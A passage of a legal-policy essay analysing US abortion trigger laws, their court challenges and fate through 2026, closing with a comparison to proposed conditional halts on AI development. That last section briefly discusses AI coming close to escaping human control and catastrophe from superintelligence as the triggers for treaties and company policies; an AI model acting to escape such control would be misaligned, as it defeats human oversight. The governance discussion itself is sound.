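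That case arose from the Napoleonic Wars. Congress had let a ban on British and French imports expire. In 1810 it provided that if one country stopped interfering with neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would return against the other. The president had to proclaim the first country's change of policy. James Madison did so for France in November 1810, the ban on British goods returned the following February, and officials in New Orleans seized a cargo from Liverpool. The owner's lawyer argued that Congress could not give a proclamation the force of law. The justices saw no reason why Congress should not revive its old act "either expressly or conditionally". The 1810 act worked much like an abortion trigger with certification, though it was less clear that its triggering event had happened than that *Roe* had fallen, since France went on seizing American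 ships after Madison's proclamation.

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a tariff act that let in sugar, coffee and a few other goods free of duty. The president had to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The majority held that he was only finding a fact on which Congress had made the law depend. Two justices disagreed on this point, because deciding whether a duty is unreasonable takes judgment.

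They were right about that, and the Court later stopped claiming otherwise. *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) concerned a tariff act that let the president adjust duties to match the difference between production costs at home and abroad. The Court upheld it because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. Since then, Congress has been able to leave officials a great deal of judgment as long as it supplies a standard. The Court struck down two federal statutes in 1935 for lacking a standard, and has upheld some very broad grants of power since.

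Most of the abortion triggers would pass this test easily. North Dakota's attorney general had to certify that a document had been issued, and Kentucky's trigger required no official finding. Mississippi's forecast left more room for judgment but still had a standard. Wyoming's clause would be the easiest to attack, because it let the governor certify the ban but set no standard for refusing.

In *The Problem with Dobbs and the Rule of Legality*, law professor Aceves (2022) argues that trigger laws go beyond what these precedents allow, and that Texas let the US Supreme Court decide "if, when, and even how" its ban would begin. The Court's ruling did settle those things, but the justices got no authority from Texas, whereas an official with delegated power acts because a statute authorizes it. The justices had to decide whether the Constitution protects abortion because of a lawsuit over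 Mississippi's 15-week ban, and they could have ruled the same way if Texas had passed nothing. Texas made its law depend on what the Court did, much as Congress had made its import ban depend on what France did.

Aceves also relies on *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Court struck down a provision that let one chamber of Congress veto executive decisions. The comparison does not suit Texas, whose trigger law passed both chambers and went to the governor like any other bill. It suits North Dakota's 2007 trigger much better, because a committee of legislators could have started that ban without a vote in either chamber. North Dakota's 2019 rewrite removed this problem.

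These precedents are all federal, and state courts have their own rules because the US Constitution does not govern how a state divides power among its own branches. Washington's highest court held in 1909 that a legislature may let an act begin "upon the happening of some event". The Texas Supreme Court was stricter in 2000, when it struck down a statute that let private landowners decide "whether, how, and to what extent" public duties applied to them. Many states also forbid their legislatures to adopt future federal rules in advance. Kentucky is one of them. Unusually, Section 60 of its constitution also prohibits, with some exceptions, laws that take effect "upon the approval of any other authority than the General Assembly", the state's legislature. This made Kentucky a promising place to challenge a trigger.

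### The delegation claims in Kentucky

EMW Women's Surgical Center and Planned Parenthood sued in Louisville on 27 June 2022. Besides claims about their patients' rights under the state constitution, they made two claims about delegation. They argued that the legislature had left the US Supreme Court to define a Kentucky crime, and that the ban violated Section 60 because it took effect only with the approval of outside authorities.

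The clinics' best precedent was *Dawson v. Hamilton* (1958), in which Kentucky's highest court struck down a law that adopted future federal time standards. In *Appellees' Response to Appellant's Opening Brief* (2022), the clinics' lawyers, Gatnarek, Amiri and colleagues, quoted that court's view that a legislature must define crimes "in view of the then existing conditions" when the need for a statute arises. Kentucky's legislators had defined this crime in 2019, when they could only guess at the conditions in which it would apply. The lawyers also stressed that the ban was to apply only "to the extent permitted" by a future ruling. They could have added that, after a narrower ruling than *Dobbs*, federal judges would have set the limits of a Kentucky felony.

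In *Attorney General Daniel Cameron's Motion to Dismiss*, Cameron (2022) answered that the legislature had only named an event. He cited a long-standing Kentucky rule that a legislature cannot delegate the power to make a law, but can delegate a power "to determine some fact or state of things" on which the law depends. The US Supreme Court had quoted the same sentence, from a Pennsylvania case, in *Field v. Clark*. Cameron added that as early as 1916 a Kentucky court had allowed a law to depend on the acts of an out-of-state body. He called the phrase "to the extent permitted" a savings clause. Legislators had chosen to ban nearly all abortions, and in his view that choice would have stood even if the Supreme Court had allowed bans only from 15 weeks.

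Cameron seems to have had the better argument. In *Dawson*, a federal body would have written the content of Kentucky's rule, whereas the abortion ban had been in a Kentucky statute since 2019. Nobody could have set a clock in Kentucky without looking up the federal standard. The passage about existing conditions counts against dormant laws, but taken literally it would rule out every contingent statute, and Kentucky's courts had allowed those for decades.

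The clinics' point about "to the extent permitted" is harder to dismiss, since after a partial ruling Kentucky doctors, like those in Louisiana, would have had to find the ban's limits in a federal opinion. Still, every state law gives way to the federal Constitution, with or without that phrase. The two sides also argued over an Iowa rule that lets courts there hear cases against out-of-state defendants as far as federal due process allows. The clinics called the example irrelevant, but it seems fair, since the rule's reach changes whenever the US Supreme Court revises its view of due process. Unlike with the Iowa rule, people can go to prison for misjudging the reach of an abortion ban, but that raises a concern about fair notice more than about delegation.

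On Section 60, Cameron distinguished a law that starts once stated conditions exist from one that then still needs somebody's discretionary approval. Kentucky's trigger was self-executing, so nobody had that discretion. The clinics replied that the main case Cameron relied on concerned a statute already in effect, one part of which would operate only if certain bonds went unsold, whereas the abortion ban was to "become effective" only on a ruling. The wording does differ, and Section 60 does refer to laws taking effect. But the section forbids making a law wait for approval, and the justices in *Dobbs* did not approve or disapprove of anything Kentucky had passed.

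Some other states' designs would be vulnerable under Cameron's distinction. If Kentucky had copied Wyoming, where the governor "may" certify the ban, its law would have needed discretionary approval from someone outside the legislature, which Section 60 forbids. A drafter who adds a certifier to make the start date clearer may therefore create a delegation problem that a self-executing trigger does not have.

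### What the Kentucky courts decided

Judge Mitch Perry sided with the clinics on 22 July 2022 and blocked the ban. One of his several grounds was that the legislature had delegated its power to the US Supreme Court. The ruling was provisional, because at this stage he needed to find only a serious question that deserved a trial. A critic in National Review complained that Perry had dealt with delegation in a single paragraph. An appeals judge lifted the injunction on 1 August, presuming that the statute was valid and leaving the delegation question for later.

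The case reached the state's highest court that autumn. In February 2023, *Cameron v. EMW Women's Surgical Center* (Lambert, 2023) held that the clinics could not sue over their patients' rights but could pursue both delegation claims, because the ban had reduced their business. Cameron had argued that these claims were a general grievance about government that any Kentuckian could share, which is not enough to bring a lawsuit. If he had won that point, hardly anyone except a doctor facing charges could have challenged the trigger.

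The clinics' lost business gave them standing to sue, but it did not justify an injunction, which requires irreparable harm. Kentucky courts do not treat lost income as irreparable harm. Lambert also faulted Perry for not starting from the presumption that the legislature had acted constitutionally. The ban stayed in force, and the delegation claims went back to Perry for a decision.

Only three of the seven justices expressed a view on those claims. Justice Bisig, joined by Justice Keller, wrote in one sentence that the arguments about delegation and vagueness "raise valid questions". Only Justice Nickell analyzed them. He described the ban as "a variety of contingent legislation", a kind that courts generally uphold, and relied on *Hampton*. He thought *Dawson* did not apply because Kentucky had only set an indefinite starting time and had not adopted federal law as its own. His reasoning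 is the most careful judicial treatment in the case, but no other justice joined it. He also thought the clinics had no right to sue.

Lambert also raised the question of what the clinics would gain by winning. The statute would fall only if a court could not sever the trigger. If a court did sever it, the ban would become an ordinary criminal statute with nothing to postpone it, and after *Dobbs* nothing in federal law would stop it either. The clinics could have won the argument and still faced the ban. A judge might well refuse to sever, because legislators in 2019 had not voted for an unconditional ban. Anyone drafting a trigger law should still decide in advance whether the ban should survive if a court removes the condition.

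The claims never got that far. The clinics asked to end the case on 20 June 2023, and Perry dismissed it a week later, exactly a year after they sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *EMW Women's Surgical Center v. Cameron*, both sides agreed to the dismissal, which was without prejudice, so the clinics could file the claims again. The clinics probably had little reason to continue. Lambert's opinion had left them unable to challenge the separate heartbeat ban, so even a complete victory over the trigger law would have allowed abortions only until about six weeks.

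The delegation objection therefore succeeded in one provisional ruling in Kentucky and in no final one. The statute contained everything a judge needed to answer the question when it passed in 2019, but nobody could challenge it until it took effect. Partly for that reason, the question first came to court after clinics had already begun turning patients away.

### The objection that nobody knew the start date

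Perry also held that the trigger was too vague, because it did not make clear when the ban began. The clinics had suggested it could be either 24 June, the day of the opinion, or 19 July, when they expected the Supreme Court to send out its judgment. Perry pointed to two attorneys general in other states who had waited for the judgment.

The argument for 24 June was strong despite this. The National Review article pointed out that those states' laws depended on a judgment, while Kentucky's depended on a "decision". Cameron supported the ordinary reading with a legal dictionary, which defines an opinion as a court's written statement explaining its decision.

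Lambert avoided the question by declaring it moot, since both dates had passed by February 2023. The opinion still gave the second date as 19 July, a week before the judgment issued. The mistake did not affect the result, but it is a surprising one for a state's highest court to make seven months later.

Challengers who want a ruling on a trigger law's start date have to get one quickly, as the North Dakota clinic did. Doctors need an answer in the first days after the triggering event, and a court can decline to decide the question once the last possible start date has passed. After that, the answer matters only to someone charged over an abortion performed during the disputed days.

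### The objection that the law was void from the start

Aceves's main argument goes further than the delegation objection. It rests on the rule of legality, the principle that there can be no crime without a valid law. *Roe* and *Casey* were binding when legislators passed the trigger laws, so Aceves argues that the legislatures exceeded their powers and the statutes were never laws at all. On this view, *Dobbs* could not put them into effect, and any state that wanted to ban abortion had to pass a new statute after June 2022.

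Old case law supports this view. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court said an unconstitutional act is as inoperative "as though it had never been passed". Bisig quoted a similar statement from a 1951 Kentucky case, that such a statute "is no law at all", but she used it to argue that a state suffers no harm when it cannot enforce an unconstitutional statute.

Jonathan Mitchell, a former solicitor general of Texas, holds the opposing view, which Aceves sets out before rejecting it. In a 2018 article, Mitchell called the idea that courts delete statutes the "writ-of-erasure fallacy". He argued that a court that finds a statute unconstitutional declines to apply it and may order officials not to enforce it. The statute stays in the code until the legislature repeals it, so it can operate again if a later court abandons the precedent.

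Mitchell's account better fits what courts do. In 1923 the US Supreme Court held the District of Columbia's minimum wage law for women unconstitutional, and in 1937 it overruled that decision. Congress had never repealed the law, and the US attorney general advised that it was valid again without a new vote. A court in the District later agreed. This history is hard to reconcile with the sweeping language in *Norton*.

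William Treanor and Gene Sperling objected to automatic revival in a 1993 *Columbia Law Review* article, on more practical grounds than Aceves. They argued that legislators have little reason to repeal a law that courts have already blocked, so its presence in the code is poor evidence that a current majority wants it. This is a serious argument against reviving a law like Texas's 1925 abortion ban. It is weaker against a trigger law, because legislators passed it knowing that *Roe* prevented enforcement and specified that they wanted the ban if *Roe* fell.

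One judge accepted the void-from-the-start argument in a case about Georgia's 2019 heartbeat ban, which had no trigger of its own but whose revival set off Idaho's second trigger. In November 2022 Judge Robert McBurney ruled that the ban had violated binding precedent when legislators passed it, so they would have to pass it again. The Georgia Supreme Court reversed him in October 2023. It reasoned that *Dobbs* had corrected an error about what the Constitution means without changing the Constitution, and that courts had to judge the ban by the corrected reading.

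A trigger law like Kentucky's has a defense that Georgia's ban lacked, because it forbade nothing while *Roe* stood, and it is hard to say what part of *Roe* it violated. Georgia's ban was meant to apply while *Roe* was still binding, so it conflicted with *Roe* from the moment it passed. Aceves would presumably answer that a legislature cannot use a power it does not yet have. But legislators sometimes write a law before they have the power to enforce it. The best example is Prohibition, which Aceves mentions as perhaps the closest parallel to the sudden criminalization that followed *Dobbs*.

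The Eighteenth Amendment banned the sale of alcohol from January 1920, a year after ratification. Congress passed the main enforcement act in October 1919, and a defendant argued that this was too early because the amendment had not yet taken effect. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Druggan v. Anderson* (1925). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, citing *The Brig Aurora*, added that Congress could probably have passed such a law even before ratification, on condition that the states ratified. That is almost exactly how a trigger law works, though Holmes made the point as a side remark, and about a constitutional amendment rather than the overruling of a precedent.

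The objection is therefore weakest against the kind of statute that Aceves most wants to defeat. The Kentucky clinics did not raise it, although they challenged the trigger on four other grounds. The objection gives a legislature that expects a legal barrier to fall one more reason to write a trigger law instead of passing a ban that takes effect immediately and waiting for the courts to change course.

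### The objection that legislators escape responsibility

A dormant ban is much easier to vote for than a live one, which legislators have to answer for as soon as it takes effect. It pleases supporters at once, and opponents have no closed clinics or arrested doctors to point to. By the time the ban operates, many of the people who voted for it may have left office. Aceves makes a related point, that trigger laws "bind future polities". Law students, including Heidi Alexander, had been writing about the democratic side of trigger laws for years before that. Alexander's article appeared in the Rutgers Law Review in 2009, the same year as Matthew Berns's "Trigger Laws" in the Georgetown Law Journal.

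The low political risk of voting for a trigger law may also affect what legislators write. Kentucky's ban had no exception for rape, incest or severe fetal abnormalities. A legislator in 2019 could vote for it without facing a constituent whom it affected, and doctors had less reason to press for clearer medical exceptions than if the ban were starting that summer. No one can know whether a bill that took effect immediately would have come out differently. Legislators who passed outright bans while *Roe* was in force had similar freedom, because they could expect a judge to block the bans.

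One reply is that voters had time to object. The laws were public, supporters had advertised them, and an ordinary majority could have repealed them, as Illinois did with its older declaration. Kentucky's voters had even longer notice, because decades before the trigger law the legislature had declared that if the courts reversed *Roe*, the state's policy of protecting life before birth "shall be fully restored". Cameron reported that the declaration passed 26 to 2 in one chamber and 80 to 7 in the other.

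The reply is stronger for some states than for others. South Dakota held eight general elections for its legislature between passing its trigger law and *Dobbs*, and the four states that acted in 2019 each held one. Texas, Oklahoma and Wyoming held none, because their next legislative elections came in November 2022. Before the law was triggered, voters there had no chance to replace the legislators who had passed it.

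Even where there were elections, it is hard to organize a campaign against a law that has no effect yet. Illinois took four decades to repeal its declaration. Kentucky voters who disliked the trigger law in 2020 were also choosing legislators based on taxes, schools and the pandemic. In November 2022, with the ban in force, the state's voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have ruled out a right to abortion. The result suggests that public support for a ban this strict was weaker than the large majorities in the legislature implied, though the vote was not on repealing the ban.

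A trigger also means that legislators do not have to vote again before the law takes effect. Kentucky's legislature was not in session on 24 June 2022, and its next regular session began in January. Without a trigger law, supporters would have needed a new bill, and legislators would have had to defend its exceptions knowing that it would soon apply to patients. Instead, the ban took effect without a new vote, and opponents needed a majority to stop it. Supporters would say that the trigger was meant to spare them a second vote, since they had already won the first.

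The objection that trigger laws are too easy to vote for is fair, but courts do not ordinarily strike down a statute for that reason. In Kentucky it came up only indirectly, through the passage in *Dawson* about judging conditions when the need for a law arises. Legislators who take the objection seriously could make a dormant law expire after a few years unless a later legislature renews it. Each renewal would put members on record again and let them update the text. But opponents could end the law at each deadline just by blocking a vote, so a movement that has waited decades for its triggering event is unlikely to accept an expiry date.

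## What happened to the bans after they took effect

*Dobbs* removed the federal barrier to the bans, but each ban still had to comply with its state's constitution and could be changed by later legislatures or voters. By December 2026, nine of the thirteen trigger laws were in force. North Dakota and Wyoming had replaced theirs, Missouri's voters had overridden theirs, and an injunction had blocked Utah's for more than four years.

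### North Dakota's two bans

After Judge Romanick blocked the trigger ban for the second time, on 25 August 2022, the lawsuit shifted from the certification to North Dakota's constitution, which guarantees the rights to defend life and to pursue safety and happiness. On 16 March 2023, in *Wrigley v. Romanick*, the North Dakota Supreme Court refused to lift the injunction. The justices held that these rights include a right to an abortion that preserves the woman's life or health. They did not decide whether the constitution protects abortion in any other circumstances.

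The trigger ban failed because of how it handled emergencies. It made nearly every abortion a felony and gave doctors only an affirmative defense, so a doctor who ended a pregnancy to save a patient's life could be arrested and charged, and would then have to prove in court that the abortion had been necessary. The ban gave no defense to a doctor who performed an abortion to prevent a serious injury rather than a death.

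North Dakota's legislature, which normally meets every other year, was in session and already considering a replacement. Governor Doug Burgum signed the new ban, SB 2150, on 24 April 2023, and it took effect immediately. It still covers every stage of pregnancy, but it has true exceptions for preventing death or a serious health risk and, in the first six weeks, for rape and incest.

The Fargo clinic, which had moved to Minnesota by then, challenged the new ban along with several doctors. Romanick struck it down on 12 September 2024, finding that the state constitution protects abortion until viability and that doctors could not tell from the text when a health risk was serious enough to allow an abortion. The state supreme court declined to suspend his ruling during the appeal.

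On 21 November 2025, three of the five justices who heard the case agreed that SB 2150 was too vague to enforce. The ban, a criminal law that applies to doctors, came back into force anyway because North Dakota's constitution requires four votes to strike down a statute.

### State constitutions in Utah, Wyoming and Oklahoma

Utah's ban was in effect for three days in June 2022 before a judge blocked it. Planned Parenthood argued that it violated several state constitutional guarantees, including equal rights for women and a right to decide the makeup of one's family. On 1 August 2024 the Utah Supreme Court voted four to one to keep the injunction in place. It held that these claims raised serious issues for trial, but did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. Abortion therefore stayed legal until 18 weeks under an older law.

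Judge Melissa Owens blocked Wyoming's trigger ban under a 2012 amendment to the state constitution that gives competent adults the right to make their own health care decisions. Voters had adopted the amendment largely in reaction to the Affordable Care Act. In 2023, legislators passed a replacement ban, the Life is a Human Right Act, which stated that abortion is not health care. They also passed a separate ban on abortion pills. Owens ruled against both laws in November 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Wyoming Supreme Court strikes down abortion bans*. The Wyoming Supreme Court agreed with her in *State v. Johnson* on 6 January 2026. It held that abortion is health care despite the statute's wording, and that restrictions on it must survive the strictest constitutional test.

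Some legislators then sought a constitutional amendment, but the effort failed in the 2026 session. The legislature passed a heartbeat ban instead. Governor Gordon signed it in March, though the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that he had misgivings about its lack of an exception for rape or incest. Judge Dan Forgey blocked the ban on 24 April. *Casper Judge Blocks Wyoming's 'Heartbeat' Abortion Ban* (McFarland, 2026) reports that it was the fourth near-total ban Wyoming judges had blocked in four years.

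This time the legislators had included a new trigger in case a court stopped the heartbeat ban. It let officials certify a fallback that prohibits abortion only after viability. Gordon certified the fallback a week after Forgey's order, as the News Letter Journal's *Gordon certifies backup abortion rule after court blocks Heartbeat Act* reported. In 2022 the state's two-step certification had taken four weeks.

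The certification may have come too early. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Human heartbeat act* summarizes the condition as certification that a court "has held" the heartbeat restrictions unconstitutional, but Forgey had found only that the challengers would probably win. Based on that wording, opponents could argue, as the Fargo clinic did in 2022, that officials certified an event that had not yet happened. They have little reason to sue over it, since few abortions take place after viability.

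Wyoming has also appealed a ruling against lesser restrictions, including mandatory ultrasounds, according to *Wyoming AG asks high court to rebuff ruling on 3 abortion laws* (Wolfson, 23 November 2026).

In Oklahoma, the 1910 ban that the trigger revived outlasted three bans from 2022. On 21 March 2023 the state supreme court held, five to four, that the Oklahoma constitution's guarantees of inherent rights and due process protect an abortion necessary to preserve the woman's life. The justices struck down one of the 2022 bans because it made doctors wait for a medical emergency. They left the 1910 ban in force because its exception covers any abortion needed to preserve life. In May 2023 they struck down the other two, which relied on private lawsuits for enforcement.

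Other state courts rejected similar claims. The Idaho Supreme Court held 3–2 in January 2023 that the state constitution contains no fundamental right to abortion. Mississippi's highest court had recognized such a right in 1998, but a trial judge let the trigger ban take effect in July 2022 because she expected the court to abandon that precedent now that *Roe* had been overturned. Legislatures could not have predicted all these outcomes from the text of their constitutions. Wyoming's 2012 amendment does not mention abortion, and North Dakota's guarantee of life and safety resembles clauses in many other states.

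### Votes in Missouri, South Dakota and Idaho

In November 2024, about 52% of Missouri voters approved a state constitutional amendment protecting abortion until viability. Clinics did not reopen at once, because the trigger ban and the state's licensing rules were still in the code. A judge blocked the ban in December and the licensing rules the following February. The state supreme court then made her reconsider under a different legal standard, and she blocked both again in July 2025.

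In November 2026, Missouri legislators asked voters to reverse the decision. Their proposal would have banned most abortions, with exceptions for medical emergencies, fetal anomalies, rape and incest, and would also have prohibited gender transition treatment for minors. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026) reports that voters rejected it, so the right to abortion until viability stands. As Kellogg (2026) pointed out in *Missourians reject Amendment 3, keeping abortion legal in the state*, both measures had the same ballot number, so supporters of abortion rights had to campaign for Amendment 3 in 2024 and against a different Amendment 3 in 2026.

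Missouri voters also made it harder for legislators to overturn measures that citizens have approved. Spoerre (2026) reported in *Missourians rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they’re not giving up yet* that Republican opponents of abortion were already looking for other ways to restrict it.

Voters in South Dakota and Idaho kept their bans. About 59% of South Dakotans rejected an abortion-rights amendment in 2024. In November 2026, about 56% of Idaho voters rejected a proposal to restore abortion rights, which needed a simple majority to pass (Luchetta 2026, *Prop 1 fails*). A victory in Idaho would have been less secure than Missouri's because Idaho citizens can propose statutes but not constitutional amendments, so the legislature could have repealed the measure by an ordinary vote.

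These results weaken the objection that a trigger law permanently avoids democratic judgment. Voters in three states have now decided whether to keep a ban that was already in effect, and two of the three kept it. But these votes depended on state rules for citizen petitions, which are unrelated to the trigger. Tennessee and Texas have no statewide citizen initiative, so voters there can change the ban only by electing different legislators.

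### A narrower federal right in Idaho

Challenges under the US Constitution also continued after *Dobbs*. Stacey Seyb, an Idaho doctor, argued that the Constitution still protects an abortion needed to preserve a woman's health, and in August 2026 a federal judge, B. Lynn Winmill, agreed. The Catholic Herald's *Idaho attorney general appeals ruling on state abortion laws* reports that he relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, as *Roe* had. His order covered physical illness and serious mental health conditions that raise the risk of suicide. He later limited the order to Seyb while the state appealed.

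The Ninth Circuit suspended the order on 30 October by two votes to one (Wiessner, 2026, *US court lifts ruling requiring Idaho to allow some abortions*). Judge Kim Wardlaw reasoned that if the Constitution contains no right to abortion, it contains none for particular circumstances. Judge Marsha Berzon answered that *Dobbs* had dealt explicitly only with elective abortions. Wardlaw's reading fits the broad language of *Dobbs* better, though Berzon is right that the Mississippi law in that case had an exception for medical emergencies, so the justices did not have to consider a ban without one. The appeal is still pending. If Seyb wins, Idaho's ban will remain in effect but prohibit fewer abortions than its text does.

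### Kentucky's definition of a human being

Jessica Kalb of Louisville had a daughter through in vitro fertilization and was paying to store nine more embryos. She canceled an embryo transfer planned for August 2022 because *Roe* had fallen and she was uncertain about Kentucky's abortion laws. She feared, among other things, being charged with homicide if she discarded the embryos. That October she sued the state, arguing that the trigger law was too vague and violated her religious freedom as a Jewish woman who considers having children a commandment.

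On 1 May 2026, Judge Brian Edwards rejected the religious claims but declared the trigger law and the state's general abortion definitions void for vagueness as to the scope of the term "human being" (Jefferson Circuit Court, *Opinion and Order*, 2026).

Edwards thought it clear that Kalb could not be prosecuted under the trigger law, which covers acts done to a pregnant woman, or under the fetal homicide statute, which exempts fertility treatment. He was concerned about the general homicide statute, which does not define a person. A prosecutor might therefore apply the abortion chapter's definition of a human being as any member of the species "from fertilization until death". The Kentucky Supreme Court had ruled this out in 2004, but Edwards read that decision as depending on *Roe*'s viability rule and concluded that it no longer protected anyone. If so, the overruling of *Roe* both triggered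 the ban and removed a safeguard elsewhere in Kentucky's criminal law.

The ruling has weaknesses. Edwards wrote that the legislature passed the ban after *Dobbs* and over a governor's veto, but it passed in 2019. He cited no prosecution over stored embryos. His closest example was a Wolfe County woman indicted for fetal homicide in January 2026 after she allegedly took medication to end a pregnancy. Those charges were later dropped. The state attorney general had also advised that the ban does not apply to IVF embryos, though Edwards correctly replied that this advice would not bind a later prosecutor.

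The order does not reopen Kentucky's clinics. It contains no injunction, leaves the ban on performing abortions mostly in place, and can be appealed. Edwards urged legislators to settle the matter with an express exemption for IVF, as Alabama's legislature did after a court there treated stored embryos as children.

### Repairs after the bans began

Legislatures in at least six of the thirteen states rewrote or replaced their bans after *Dobbs*. Most of the changes concerned when a doctor may treat pregnancy complications. Some dealt with ectopic pregnancies, which develop outside the womb and can kill the woman, and molar pregnancies, in which abnormal tissue grows in the womb.

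| State | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2023 | Replaced affirmative defenses with exceptions; excluded ectopic and molar pregnancies |
| Kentucky | 2025 | Listed treatments that doctors may give, including for miscarriage, sepsis and hemorrhage |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Replaced the ban; turned affirmative defenses into exceptions and added serious health risks |
| Tennessee | 2023 | Replaced the affirmative defense with an exception; excluded ectopic and molar pregnancies |
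| Tennessee | 2025 | Named conditions that can justify an abortion, such as severe preeclampsia |
| Texas | 2023 | Added an affirmative defense for ectopic pregnancy and for waters that break too early |
| Texas | 2025 | Made clear that doctors need not wait until the danger is imminent |
| Wyoming | 2023 | Replaced the ban; declared that abortion is not health care |

Tennessee's original ban had no exceptions. A doctor who removed an ectopic pregnancy could be charged with a felony and would then have to prove that the operation was necessary to prevent death or irreversible injury. With an exception for such cases, the operation would not have been a crime. Supporters of the ban said that no reasonable prosecutor would bring such a charge. That was probably true, but doctors also have to consider that a less reasonable one might, and a charge alone can interrupt a career.

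Parts of the change were worse for doctors. Tennessee's old defense depended on the doctor's "good faith" judgment, while the new exception requires "reasonable" judgment, so prosecutors can call other doctors to testify that the decision was wrong. Idaho kept the good-faith standard but limited its rape and incest exception to the first trimester, a limit the original ban did not have.

Texas did the reverse in 2023, adding an affirmative defense to a ban that already had a medical exception. The defense gave doctors a specific rule to cite for the two conditions it names, but only after they were accused. The 2025 act was more useful because it clarified the exception itself. That act followed reports by ProPublica, an investigative news organization, of women who died after delays in their care.

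### Whether dormancy made the drafting worse

The affirmative defenses are the best evidence that legislators draft carelessly when they do not expect a law to take effect. Idaho, Missouri, North Dakota and Tennessee wrote such defenses into dormant bans. Three of the four legislatures removed them in their first regular session after *Dobbs*, and Missouri's voters overrode the ban before its legislature did the same. If legislators had seriously considered how a hospital would work under these defenses, they might have written exceptions from the start.

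But Tennessee's 2020 heartbeat ban, which was to take effect immediately, also gave doctors only an affirmative defense for medical emergencies. Idaho's 2021 heartbeat ban was dormant, yet it had true exceptions. So whether a state used an affirmative defense did not depend simply on whether the ban was dormant.

Texas is a better comparison, since Tennessee's legislators could expect a court to block the 2020 ban. In the spring of 2021, the Texas legislature passed both the trigger law and a heartbeat ban that private citizens would enforce through lawsuits. Legislators designed the heartbeat ban so that courts would not block it while *Roe* still stood, and it took effect that September. The two laws had very similar medical exceptions, and the 2025 act had to clarify both.

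Bans that legislators wrote after *Dobbs* also had problems. North Dakota's replacement took effect the day the governor signed it, but three justices found it too vague. Wyoming's 2026 heartbeat ban was not dormant either, and its challengers said its language could delay urgent care. Oklahoma's justices upheld an exception from 1910 but struck down one from 2022.

Dormancy probably matters more because it delays finding mistakes. Hospital lawyers have little reason to study a ban that nobody can enforce, and doctors have no cases to report. Tennessee's ban was three years old before anyone had to treat a patient under it, and North Dakota's was fifteen years old when a court first examined its emergency provisions. A legislature can find some of these mistakes while the law is still dormant by asking the people who would have to comply to work through real cases.

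The number of amendments is not a reliable measure of how well a ban was drafted. Legislators amend a law when they see a problem and have the votes to fix it, so an unamended ban may be well drafted, or no one in power may want to change it.

### The thirteen laws in December 2026

Ten of the thirteen trigger-law states now enforce a ban at every stage of pregnancy, nine through the trigger law and North Dakota through a law that replaced it. Alabama, Indiana and West Virginia, which never passed trigger laws, enforce similar bans. That brings the number of states with such bans to thirteen, matching the counts by the San Mateo Daily Journal in March 2026 and Wiessner in October.

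| State | Status of the trigger law | Main developments since it was triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | In force | No court has blocked it |
| Idaho | In force | Amended in 2023; voters rejected an abortion-rights measure in November 2026; federal appeal pending |
| Kentucky | In force | Amended in 2025; trial judge declared its definition of "human being" too vague in May 2026 |
| Louisiana | In force | Operates alongside the two bans from 2022 |
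| Mississippi | In force | Trial judge refused to block it in July 2022 |
| Missouri | Overridden | Constitutional amendment in 2024; voters rejected a new ban in November 2026 |
| North Dakota | Replaced in 2023 | Replacement struck down in 2024 and restored in November 2025 |
| Oklahoma | In force, through the 1910 ban | State supreme court struck down three newer bans in 2023 |
| South Dakota | In force | Voters rejected an abortion-rights amendment in 2024; amended text from July 2026 |
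| Tennessee | In force | Amended in 2023 and 2025 |
| Texas | In force | Amended in 2023 and 2025 |
| Utah | Blocked | State supreme court upheld the injunction in August 2024 |
| Wyoming | Replaced in 2023 | Replacement struck down in January 2026; heartbeat ban blocked in April; viability limit certified in May |

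## Conditional halts already written or proposed for AI

The thirteen abortion laws depended on a court ruling, while the halts proposed for AI mostly depend on someone finding that the technology has become too dangerous, which is much harder to establish. The clearest examples come from nonprofits and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and none of them binds a government. The European Commission proposed a related condition that would have started new duties for companies, but lawmakers replaced it with fixed dates.

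| Measure | Condition | Who decides | Timing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed 2024 | AI comes too close to escaping human control | AI safety institutes | Halt once they make that finding | Proposal |
| EU start date for high-risk duties, proposed 2025 | Technical standards or official guidance are available | European Commission | 6 or 12 months later, with latest dates | Replaced by fixed dates |
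| Anthropic's original policy, 2023 | Models outgrow the company's safeguards | Anthropic | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's current policy, 2026 | A highly capable model, plus either a clear lead or rivals with strong safeguards | Chief executive and a safety officer | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone, or until Anthropic matches its rivals | In force, voluntary |

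### Treaties and emergency powers

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *TIME* in 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control". AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangers, would decide when the risks had become unacceptable. The idea builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended in *Science*, which would take effect when a model was found to have a capability on an agreed list of dangerous capabilities.

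Governments would agree on a halt in advance because they may not have time to negotiate one once AI is about to escape control. The TIME article argued that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring AI to human level within a few months of training. After *Dobbs*, by contrast, a state without a trigger law could still pass a ban later that year.

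The condition is the weak part of the treaty. "Too close" requires a forecast, as Mississippi's "reasonably probable" did, and "unacceptable" also requires a judgment about how much risk people should bear. Two honest institutes could test the same model and disagree about whether the condition was met. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared the treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty. Any final text would have to specify whether a finding by one country's institute halts training everywhere or only in that country.

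The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a halt that would start without waiting for a trigger and end when a condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, has draft text for postponing AI that is smarter than humans at everything until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. For someone who believes this, a law that takes effect only after a warning would be no use.

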